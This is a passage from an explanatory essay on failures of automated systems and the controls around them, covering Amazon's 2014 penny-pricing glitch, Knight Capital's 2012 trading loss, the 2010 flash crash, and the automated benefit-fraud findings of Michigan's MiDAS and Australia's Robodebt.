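The Baby Best Buy figures come from Derry Daily's *DERRY COMPANY IN MORE TROUBLE OVER 1P AMAZON PRICING ERROR* (2014).

#### Why Amazon could not undo every order

Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders immediately, at no cost to the sellers. It could do this because it normally charges customers when it dispatches their goods. Cancelling an order before then involves little more than changing a record, since the customer has not paid and the goods have not been sent.

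How long a seller had to cancel an order depended on who packed it. Some sellers shipped their own goods, so a person handled each order before it left. One of them, commenting on ChannelX's report, said that the firm's packers checked prices and would never have let a penny order go. Others kept their stock in Amazon's warehouses, where staff packed and shipped orders without asking the seller, starting with express orders. Go2Games' chief executive estimated that his loss could have exceeded £300,000 if he had kept more stock there, according to *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*, a Guardian report reposted by Manchester Digital.

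The repricing program fed Amazon's listings, and the listings fed the warehouses, so the systems were tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Correcting the prices did not stop the orders already in the queue. Sellers said that penny orders were still leaving the warehouses on Monday afternoon, almost 72 hours after the fault. Stephen Palmer, whose shop had sold 59 mobile phones to one customer for a penny each, told The Guardian that once the computer had started, "it's very hard to put a human being into the process". He said Amazon dispatched the phones 24 hours after he had called to stop the order.

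The consumer group Which? said that retailers do not usually have to honour an obvious pricing mistake, but sellers still depended largely on buyers to return goods they had already received. One seller, who had lost more than 10,000 items, wrote to customers asking for returns and threatened them with debt collectors.

Cancelled orders also hurt sellers, because Amazon scores them partly on cancellations and customer feedback. One seller told Business Insider that his account had gone from excellent to poor within hours. Amazon promised not to penalise sellers for the fault, but refused to compensate them for goods already shipped and referred them to RepricerExpress. In the days after the fault, RepricerExpress had not offered compensation either, and some sellers hired lawyers.

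### Price limits since 2014

The week before the fault, Amazon had told British sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of its price checks altogether. They would have to set a minimum and maximum price for each product, or Amazon would take down any listing whose price looked wrong under its default rules. This made Amazon's check a hard limit separate from the repricing software. ChannelX's *Amazon launch their own secret repricing tool* (2016) describes how Amazon's own tool also worked between a low and a high price.

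Price limits kept a fault at another repricing company, Informed, from becoming ruinous. In April 2018 Informed made a small change to speed up its software, which accidentally left a seller's identity blank in one calculation. The program could then no longer detect when its own customer already held the Buy Box, the offer that Amazon presents to shoppers by default, so it kept cutting the price to win a position the customer already had. But the cuts stopped at each seller's minimum. Informed checked prices against the minimum and maximum as the last step before sending them to Amazon, so the checks could catch a mistake from any earlier step. Informed had also released the change in stages, so it reached only about 200 users. Pingoru's *Pricing errors for listings that have the Buy Box* (2018), the company's account, says that engineers released two patches that failed before they found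 the cause four days after the first complaint.

A limit also has to apply to the right number. In *Amazon price bug my fba items selling for 70% cheaper*, an undated thread on Amazon's British seller forum, sellers report that Amazon's data had begun to show a £4.49 delivery charge on goods with free delivery. Their repricing programs subtracted the false charge from the price of the goods. One seller responded by adding £4.49 to every minimum, which suggests that the programs had compared the minimum with a total that included the charge. That total would then have passed the check even though the customer paid far less. In a related thread, *Possible Pricing Error*, a seller describes more than 300 sales of £6 items for 67p.

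Outside Amazon, such limits are still not universal. On 15 February 2026, a missing multiplication caused $1.78 million of bad debt at Moonwell, an automated cryptocurrency lender. Borrowers put up other tokens as collateral, and if the collateral's price falls too far, the software lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral in exchange. One such token, cbETH, was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. According to Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026), a new configuration read the 1.12 but failed to multiply it by the dollar price of ether, so the software valued the token at $1.12. Automated traders repaid small debts and took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the market price.

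Rekt News' *MOONWELL* (2026) reports that this took four minutes and that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had co-written the code. However, the code was an ordinary fixed formula, and people had the chance to check it before it went live. Moonwell also had a recent warning, because another mispriced asset had left it with almost $3.7 million of bad debt in November 2025 (Web3 Is Going Just Great, *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*).

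Limits are harder to set for a lender than for a bookshop. Cryptocurrencies sometimes collapse, and a lender that ignores a real fall can end up with collateral that no longer covers its loans, so a limit tight enough to catch small errors would also cause losses. But the price of cbETH had apparently fallen by more than 99.9% in a single update. Even a very loose limit would have caught that, and could have paused lending until somebody checked the price.

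## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trades in 2012

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US broker, traded by mistake for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A share trade normally binds both sides as soon as an exchange's computers match a buyer with a seller. That leaves much less time to take back a mistake than there was with the penny orders, most of which Amazon could cancel before anyone sent the goods.

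Knight was a large, experienced firm that generally accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and most public knowledge of it comes from the SEC order that settled the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### Parent and child orders

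A broker often cannot fill a customer's order in a single trade. Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and the best price is available for 400 shares on one exchange and 300 on each of two others. The broker's software sends a separate order to each exchange. The customer's order is called the parent order, and the three smaller ones are its child orders. At Knight, a program called SMARS received parent orders from the firm's other systems and sent child orders to the market.

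Each time a child order results in a trade, known as an execution, the program adds the shares to a running count. When the count reaches 1,000, the parent order is complete and the program stops sending child orders. Without the count, it would treat a completed order as unfilled and keep buying.

### How retired code came back into use

The fault developed over nine years. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that it could use the counter in another application. After that, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg, and the fault caused no trouble for seven years because nobody was using the function.

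The New York Stock Exchange planned to open the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to let its customers take part, and intended this code to replace Power Peg. The engineers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which code handles it. A "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code.

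SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. Installing the code in stages gave little of the usual protection because the exchange's scheme had not opened yet, so the servers updated first had no live orders of the new kind to process.

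When trading began on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which rapidly sent child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS.

Knight could have prevented the failure by deleting the old code in 2003, retesting it in 2005, choosing a new flag or updating all eight servers. None of these omissions would have done harm without the others. Perrow called this kind of combination interactive complexity. The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the disaster. That is probably true, but a double-check would not have protected Knight from a different fault in SMARS.

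### The size of the error

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customer orders that set off the fault | 212 |
| Executions | Over 4 million |
| Average executions per customer order | About 19,000 |
| Average executions per second | About 1,500 |
| Shares traded | Over 397 million |
| Stocks affected | 154 |
| Shares that Knight had bought and did not want | About $3.5 billion, in 80 stocks |
| Shares that Knight had sold and did not own | About $3.15 billion, in 74 stocks |

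The averages come from dividing 4 million executions by 212 orders and, separately, by the 2,700 seconds in 45 minutes. The SEC (2013) referred to more than 4 million orders when it announced the settlement, and many later accounts repeat that figure. In the settlement order, however, the SEC gave 4 million as the number of executions and wrote only that SMARS sent "millions" of child orders.

The customers had asked for small trades, so Knight was left with the excess. It had bought too many shares of some stocks, giving it long positions that would lose money if prices fell. It had also sold shares it did not own, creating short positions, and would have to buy those shares later, at a loss if prices had risen.

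Knight's trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. Heavy buying pushes a price up, so a firm that then has to sell those shares is likely to get less than it paid. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions. Other investors who traded these stocks that morning got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

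When Knight's systems could not match a trade to an open customer order, they put it in a holding account called the 33 Account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, the sum of its long and short positions. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion gross, over 3,300 times the limit. If they all entered the 33 Account at an even pace, the account exceeded its limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop orders, so SMARS kept trading.

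### Why nobody stopped it

The first signs of trouble came before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, Knight received orders for the new scheme that customers had marked for pre-market trading. These orders did not cause the later losses, but they led an internal system to send 97 emails to a group of staff, about one a minute. The emails named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts or made anyone responsible for acting on them, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

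Most of Knight's automatic checks for wrong orders came before SMARS and examined the parent orders, which were normal. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, a check that would have caught the excess whatever its cause. Knight had no adequate equivalent of the final price check that had protected Informed's users.

One control did cover child orders. It stopped SMARS from bidding more than 9.5% above the best market price at the time the parent order arrived, or selling for more than 9.5% below it. But Knight did not apply the control to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, which included the 212. The control also limited only the price, so it could not stop a program from buying far too many shares at reasonable prices.

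Senior staff noticed the problem at the opening of the market, when they saw a large volume of trades building up in the 33 Account on PMON, Knight's main risk-monitoring screen. PMON did not display the account's limit, so a viewer had to know it already, and it gave no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. The 33 Account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these were coming from. PMON showed trades only after they had happened, so staff could not have used it to block an order. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown that stopped certain strategies when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had nothing similar for the firm as a whole.

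Somebody therefore had to decide to disconnect SMARS from the market. That was a serious step because SMARS normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it, and its technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading.

During this search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which left them with the old Power Peg code. Orders with the reused flag were still arriving, so these servers began to make the same error as the eighth. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a sudden fault, but stopping trading before investigating would have kept the error from spreading, because it would not have depended on a correct diagnosis.

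#### The earlier $7.5 million error

Knight had an earlier warning about its controls in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the exercise's test data on Monday morning to produce automatic price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then limited the quoting system's operating hours, made the system stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist.

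These changes made a repeat of the same accident less likely, but the SEC criticized Knight for not asking whether it could stop wrong orders from any of its systems, whatever caused them. Similarly, Knight's compliance reviews mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

The SEC wrote its account with hindsight, and a firm with many systems cannot predict every way they might fail. But Knight could have set a limit on its total exposure without predicting the return of Power Peg, simply by deciding how much money it could afford to risk.

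### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's program was defective, but a program can also do serious damage while following its instructions exactly. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when investors in US markets were already nervous about government debt in Europe, a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the investigation by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The fund group had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The program sold the contracts in 20 minutes, whereas the same group had earlier needed more than five hours to sell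 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how many contracts the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short periods, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes how such resales inflated the volume that the selling program was following. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next would be about 900. If resales doubled that volume, the target would rise to 1,800, even though no new investor wanted to buy. The booksellers' pricing rules had reacted to each other's output in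 a similar way.

The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, until the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. Pauses had a very different effect in the market for individual shares. Many firms' programs stopped trading automatically after the sudden fall, and a significant number of firms then withdrew altogether. The firms were protecting themselves, but their combined actions left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. Some trades went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash.

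The selling program's share of the blame remains disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, responded that the program's orders made up 1.3% of the day's volume, and less than 9% of the volume while it was selling. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports that the market-data firm Nanex found most of the program's sales came after the market had reached its lowest point. The official figures are consistent with this, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then.

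But those 35,000 contracts mattered more than their share of the volume suggests. During the fall, investors other than short-term traders sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. Without the program, they would have sold about 45,000, slightly less than they bought, if everyone else had behaved the same way. The program may therefore have set off the crash when traders were already nervous, without being the only cause. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) likewise wrote in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the official report, that "there was no one culprit".

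After the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC and the exchanges began a trial of five-minute trading pauses for individual stocks whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. These pauses respond to sudden price changes, so they do not detect a broker that is buying millions of unwanted shares at close to the normal price.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule, which would require brokers to check orders, in January 2010, before the flash crash. It adopted the rule unanimously that November (SEC, 2010). The immediate target was the practice of letting customers, such as hedge funds, send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identity. Some brokers did not check these orders at all. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared unchecked access to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license".

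The rule also applies to a broker's own trading. A broker with direct access to a market must have controls that are "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order reaches the exchange:

- block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit;
- block orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders.

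With a few exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which sets out a rule and the reasons for it, gives a hypothetical example that closely resembles what later happened at Knight. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC argued that automatic checks before trading could prevent this. Less than two years later, Knight's program averaged about 1,500 executions per second for 45 minutes.

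Most of the rule had applied to Knight and other brokers since July 2011. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the requirements. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, which was not the certification the rule required. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error but still counted it as a violation. In the SEC's first case under the rule, Knight paid a $12 million penalty, which was small compared with its trading loss.

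Rule 15c3-5's "reasonably designed" standard leaves a firm to judge its own controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to its clients, notes that the SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule, so the case helped show what the rule covered. The SEC applied it to Knight's limits on orders, and also to how the firm installed new software and what it did with unused code. Knight did not have the firm-wide limit that the rule required, so its failure does not show that automatic limits are ineffective.

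### Faulty orders since 2012

There is little public evidence on how often faulty automated orders still reach the market, partly because blocked orders rarely become news. The available cases show that the rule did not end the problem. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) lists a 2016 case in which the SEC charged the broker Merrill Lynch over failures in its trading controls that had led to "mini flash crashes", which are sudden price swings like those of 2010 but smaller. People can also start such errors by hand, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022.

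The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, was still finding weak trading controls in its inspections, according to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms had no reasonable limits on orders, or had set limits that made little sense for their business. Others exempted certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight's price control had not applied to the 212 orders. Some relied on an outside supplier's controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA did not state how common each weakness was, so its findings cannot show whether controls have improved since 2012.

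FINRA also found firms without adequate procedures for changing limits during the day. Staff could raise a limit without approval, or the firm could fail to restore the old value after a temporary increase. A limit that staff can raise at will is not a hard limit in practice. FINRA listed automatic blocks on bond orders that would exceed a threshold among the better practices. Where staff could release a suspicious order themselves, it favoured requiring them to record their reasons and having a supervisor review those reasons separately. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says the same FINRA report suggests that AI agents may need new forms of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

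Several incidents in late 2026 involved unexpected prices or orders, but none was clearly a failure like Knight's. IG Securities in Japan disclosed that it had filled some orders on 29 October at unintended prices or after delays of about two hours, according to LeapRate's *IG Securities Japan Order Fill Problem* (2026). In November the price of bitcoin in Canadian dollars briefly fell to C$24,250 on the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken, far below its price elsewhere. *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation* (Smith, 2026) attributes the fall to a shortage of buyers and sellers rather than a faulty order. Kraken let the trades stand, whereas US exchanges had cancelled the most extreme trades of the May 2010 flash crash.

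After turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices in India, traders asked the regulator to change the auction. Lai (2026) reports in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* that the head of the National Stock Exchange, Ashishkumar Chauhan, told them to retrain their trading programs instead.

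## Automated accusations of benefit fraud and debt in Michigan and Australia

Knight's staff could see the unwanted trades building up on a screen within minutes. A wrong accusation of benefit fraud is harder for the agency that makes it to notice, because its records show a debt and later perhaps a payment. Often only the accused person knows that the debt is false. Governments in Michigan (October 2013 to August 2015) and Australia (2015 to 2019) let software make accusations of this kind. Both programs guessed when people had earned their wages and held people liable if they did not reply.

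### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

To catch false claims for unemployment benefits, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants reported with what employers reported. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system applied fixed decision rules that the agency had written and a contractor had turned into code.

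Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued over the system, drew benefits from March to June 2014 and had chosen to receive the agency's messages online. The agency later detected wages she had apparently not reported for the 13 weeks from 5 April to 28 June. On 12 February 2015 MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not reply, and two weeks later MiDAS found she had committed fraud. Employees had opened the case, but the software took it from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. The agency demanded $4,706 in benefits for those weeks and a penalty four times as large, $18,824. Cole testified that she had received no messages about any of this and learned of the finding from a bill that came by post around the summer of 2016.

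Claimants who dealt with the agency online had ten days to answer a questionnaire, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS classified them as having deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers triggered a finding of fraud even when the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose. Fraud, unlike an honest mistake, requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess it.

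The agency then sent notices of the finding, and claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they did not appeal, MiDAS issued a demand for payment, and if they did not pay, it had their state and federal tax refunds diverted to the agency. When that was not enough, the agency took part of their wages. Kristen Mendyk lost $5,983.71 in this way between May 2014 and July 2016. The agency had written to an address where she no longer lived, and some of its later letters came back marked "return to sender" while it was still collecting her money.

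It is unclear whether all the people who sued were blameless. Mendyk admitted reporting her wages incorrectly, though she said it was a mistake. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency. Cole and Mendyk accepted the fraud findings in agreements with the agency while bankrupt. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it did not settle the disputed facts. But MiDAS would have made the same finding against anyone who failed to reply, even if they had done nothing wrong.

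### Income averaging

Michigan paid benefits by the week, but employers often reported wages by the quarter. To compare the two, MiDAS divided a person's wages for the quarter evenly among its weeks. An earlier opinion by the same court, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, gives the claimants' description of this "income-spreading" formula, also called income averaging.

Suppose someone earns $650 a week for the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, $2,600 in all, and then loses the job. For the other nine weeks, this person claims benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. The system divides $2,600 by 13 and assumes that the person earned $200 in every week:

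| Weeks | Actual weekly pay | Pay the claimant reported | Pay the system assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $650 | None, because there was no claim | $200 |
| 5 to 13 | $0 | $0 | $200 |

The system therefore classifies nine reports as false, one for each week of benefits, although every report and the employer's figure were correct. The error triggers no warning because the assumed wages still add up to the right total for the quarter.

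Averaging gives the right weekly figures only for people who earn the same amount every week. People who claim unemployment benefits are especially unlikely to have such steady earnings, because many worked for only part of a quarter before losing their jobs. In Cole's case, the agency's notice listed her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of the 13 weeks. The court treated the identical figures as evidence of income averaging, though she could have earned the same amount each week.

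The policy came from CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency. CSG recommended averaging when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information about earnings. Averaging was meant to fill a gap in the evidence, but MiDAS used the result as grounds for a finding of fraud.

### Shifting the burden of proof

An agency that accuses someone of fraud would normally have to produce evidence. Michigan shifted this burden of proof to claimants, who had to show that the computer had flagged them wrongly. The arrangement resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, which gives a person limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out. But in Michigan, often only the accused could veto the decision, and they might not know about the accusation.

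A missing reply is weak evidence of guilt because it has many innocent causes. MiDAS searched claims up to six years old, according to the lawsuit, so some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. The agency also did little to find out why Michelle Davison had not answered. In November 2014 the post office returned a notice it had sent her. She phoned in December with a new address, but the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it issued another finding of fraud against her.

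The questionnaire did not explain why the agency suspected a claimant, and the version used with MiDAS did not warn that failure to reply would count as fraud. CSG had recommended stating the reason for the suspicion and the amounts at stake on the form, and reducing the number of answers that would clear a claimant. The agency left out the clarifications and adopted multiple-choice answers that the software could process easily. The lawsuit cites a finding by Michigan's Auditor General that the agency had left well over 90% of calls about appeals unanswered.

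CSG had proposed that the software recommend decisions for an examiner to review, rather than make them automatically. However, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, but not to agree with it. This would have made it easier to accept a wrong recommendation than to correct it, so even this human review might have been weak.

The penalties also brought in money. *State review*, a report by the radio station Michigan Public, states that the fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. False findings appeared in the agency's accounts as income or money owed, so the accounts gave it no reason to look for them. This does not prove that the agency tolerated errors for the sake of revenue.

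### Automated and staff-assisted findings

The agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. In 2016 the state reviewed 22,427 earlier findings that the computer had made alone, and concluded that over 93% did not involve fraud. In 2017 it began reviewing earlier cases that the computer had started but staff had played some part in. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that it had reviewed 14,454 of these by May and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%.

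The gap between 93% and 47.5% suggests that human involvement prevented some false accusations. It doesn't show how many, because the software sent only some cases to investigators, and those may have had stronger evidence from the start. The state also reviewed the two groups at different times, perhaps with different standards.

In about 4,900 (72%) of the reversed staff-assisted cases, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a quarter, a problem staff had failed to catch. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13% of the cases reviewed. Staff may have trusted the computer too much (automation bias), but they also worked from the same decision rules as MiDAS, so applying a faulty rule correctly would lead them to the same wrong answer.

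The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), a press release from August of that year, gives the final totals. Later and earlier figures differ mainly in which cases they cover:

| Cases covered | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, 2016 review | 22,427 | Over 93% |
| Computer and staff, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
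| Computer alone, final total | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer and staff, final total | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups, final total | 62,784 | About 70% |

The last percentage comes from the two rows above it, where 85% of 40,195 and 44% of 22,589 add up to about 44,100 reversals. In a December 2016 headline, Michigan Public applied the 93% figure to the state's fraud findings in general, though it explained in the article that the state had reviewed only some of the 53,633 flagged cases. If the final total includes all 22,427 early cases, the state reversed a smaller share of the remaining automated findings, about 75%.

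These percentages exclude the 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through the appeals process. They are also percentages of cases rather than people. All the cases together involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case.

According to the August release, most of the people cleared of fraud in the latest review had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaging unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. The reviews therefore show how often the agency lacked grounds to accuse someone of fraud, but they probably overstate how often claimants had made no mistake.

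The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people were owed no refund because the agency had never collected the penalty. In a February 2017 court agreement, the agency promised to obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, send findings by post as well as email, and delay collection during an appeal (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on mismatches identified by a computer.

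### Robodebt

Australia's program, widely known as Robodebt, used the same kind of averaging on many more people. Its official name was initially Employment Income Matching. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), published its report that July. The legal blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the report's overview.

The Department of Human Services had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt. It treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and each year chose about 20,000 files in which an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department raised a debt only after these checks.

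Robodebt removed most of these steps. The department sent people the income figure their employer had given the tax office and told them to explain any difference online. If they did not respond, or could not disprove the figure, the software averaged the income over the period the employer had listed and calculated a debt. It could also add a 10% penalty. The department had previously used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that it reflected their real earnings.

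Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight, while an employer could give the tax office a single figure for the whole year. Peter Whiteford, an expert for the Royal Commission, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging that figure across fortnights was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who earned $13,000 over the summer and nothing during term would appear to have earned $500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights.

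Even people who cooperated could end up with a false debt. Some logged on and correctly confirmed the annual figure, with no warning that the software would then average it. Others needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

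The government expected large savings because tax and benefit records differed in 866,857 cases from three financial years. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment, and staff had already examined the most promising 20,000 or so files from each year. In a 2015 trial, only about 40% of the people contacted responded, so the department could have expected to calculate most debts by averaging.

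The last stage of a limited release involved about 1,000 people. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The scheme did not work well even as a way to save labour. The online system was so poor that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries. These staff mostly dealt with problems after the software had acted, whereas compliance officers had previously checked the evidence before anyone received a debt.

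### Warnings before and during Robodebt

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might conflict with the law, which required the department to use actual fortnightly income. A document given to ministers in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

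By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably false debts. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point, but ministers defended it instead. An in-house lawyer now advised that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", without citing any law or court decision. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the debts raised by the scheme were accurate given the information available. Officials used that report to answer critics for the next two years.

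The Ombudsman had reached that conclusion partly on misleading information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services staff while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The Commission cleared four other people. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because the admissible evidence was not strong enough to prove an offence. It announced the findings on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*.

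An appeals tribunal also rejected averaging in individual cases. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. Knight Capital had responded to its 2011 error in a similarly narrow way, but its managers had no series of rulings to show them that the problem was general.

In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the law did not permit averaging. The department never asked for a final version. The government changed its policy only after two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. That September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

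The department could have required employers to provide pay records, as it had before, so by relying on averaging it gave up better evidence to save money. Officials argued to the Ombudsman in 2018 that people had a chance to correct the figures, and that averaging was the best evidence left when they did not. This argument has some merit where a person earned a steady wage and ignored repeated requests for payslips.

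Comparing records was useful when the government followed it up with real evidence. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), about 202,000 of the 648,000 people in a lawsuit over the scheme had debts that the government calculated from payslips, bank statements and similar information. The judge thought these people's claims were weak.

### Harm, refunds and compensation

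The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion through averaging from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 per person. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by reducing their current benefits or taking their tax refunds. Many could not easily afford to pay, and some first heard of a debt from a debt collector.

The Royal Commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". In 2021, people told the Federal Court about severe anxiety, shame at being treated as cheats, and suicidal thoughts. One mother told the court that her son had taken his own life after the government demanded money that she said he did not owe. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, referred to many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt claim. These accounts do not provide a reliable total, but refunds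 could not undo the harm they describe.

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the remaining debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later uncovered new evidence, and the people suing added a claim that officials had abused their public positions. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved another A$475 million. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone the scheme had pursued.

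About 125,000 people had registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The average share is about A$3,800 before deductions, though individual payments will vary. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, an official page updated in October 2026. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

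The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Information Age reports a similar figure from the lawyers who brought the case, describing it as money won or refunded. The total appears to include all A$1.763 billion of withdrawn debts, much of which people had never paid. Refunds and compensation alone come to about A$1.34 billion.

### Differences between the two programs

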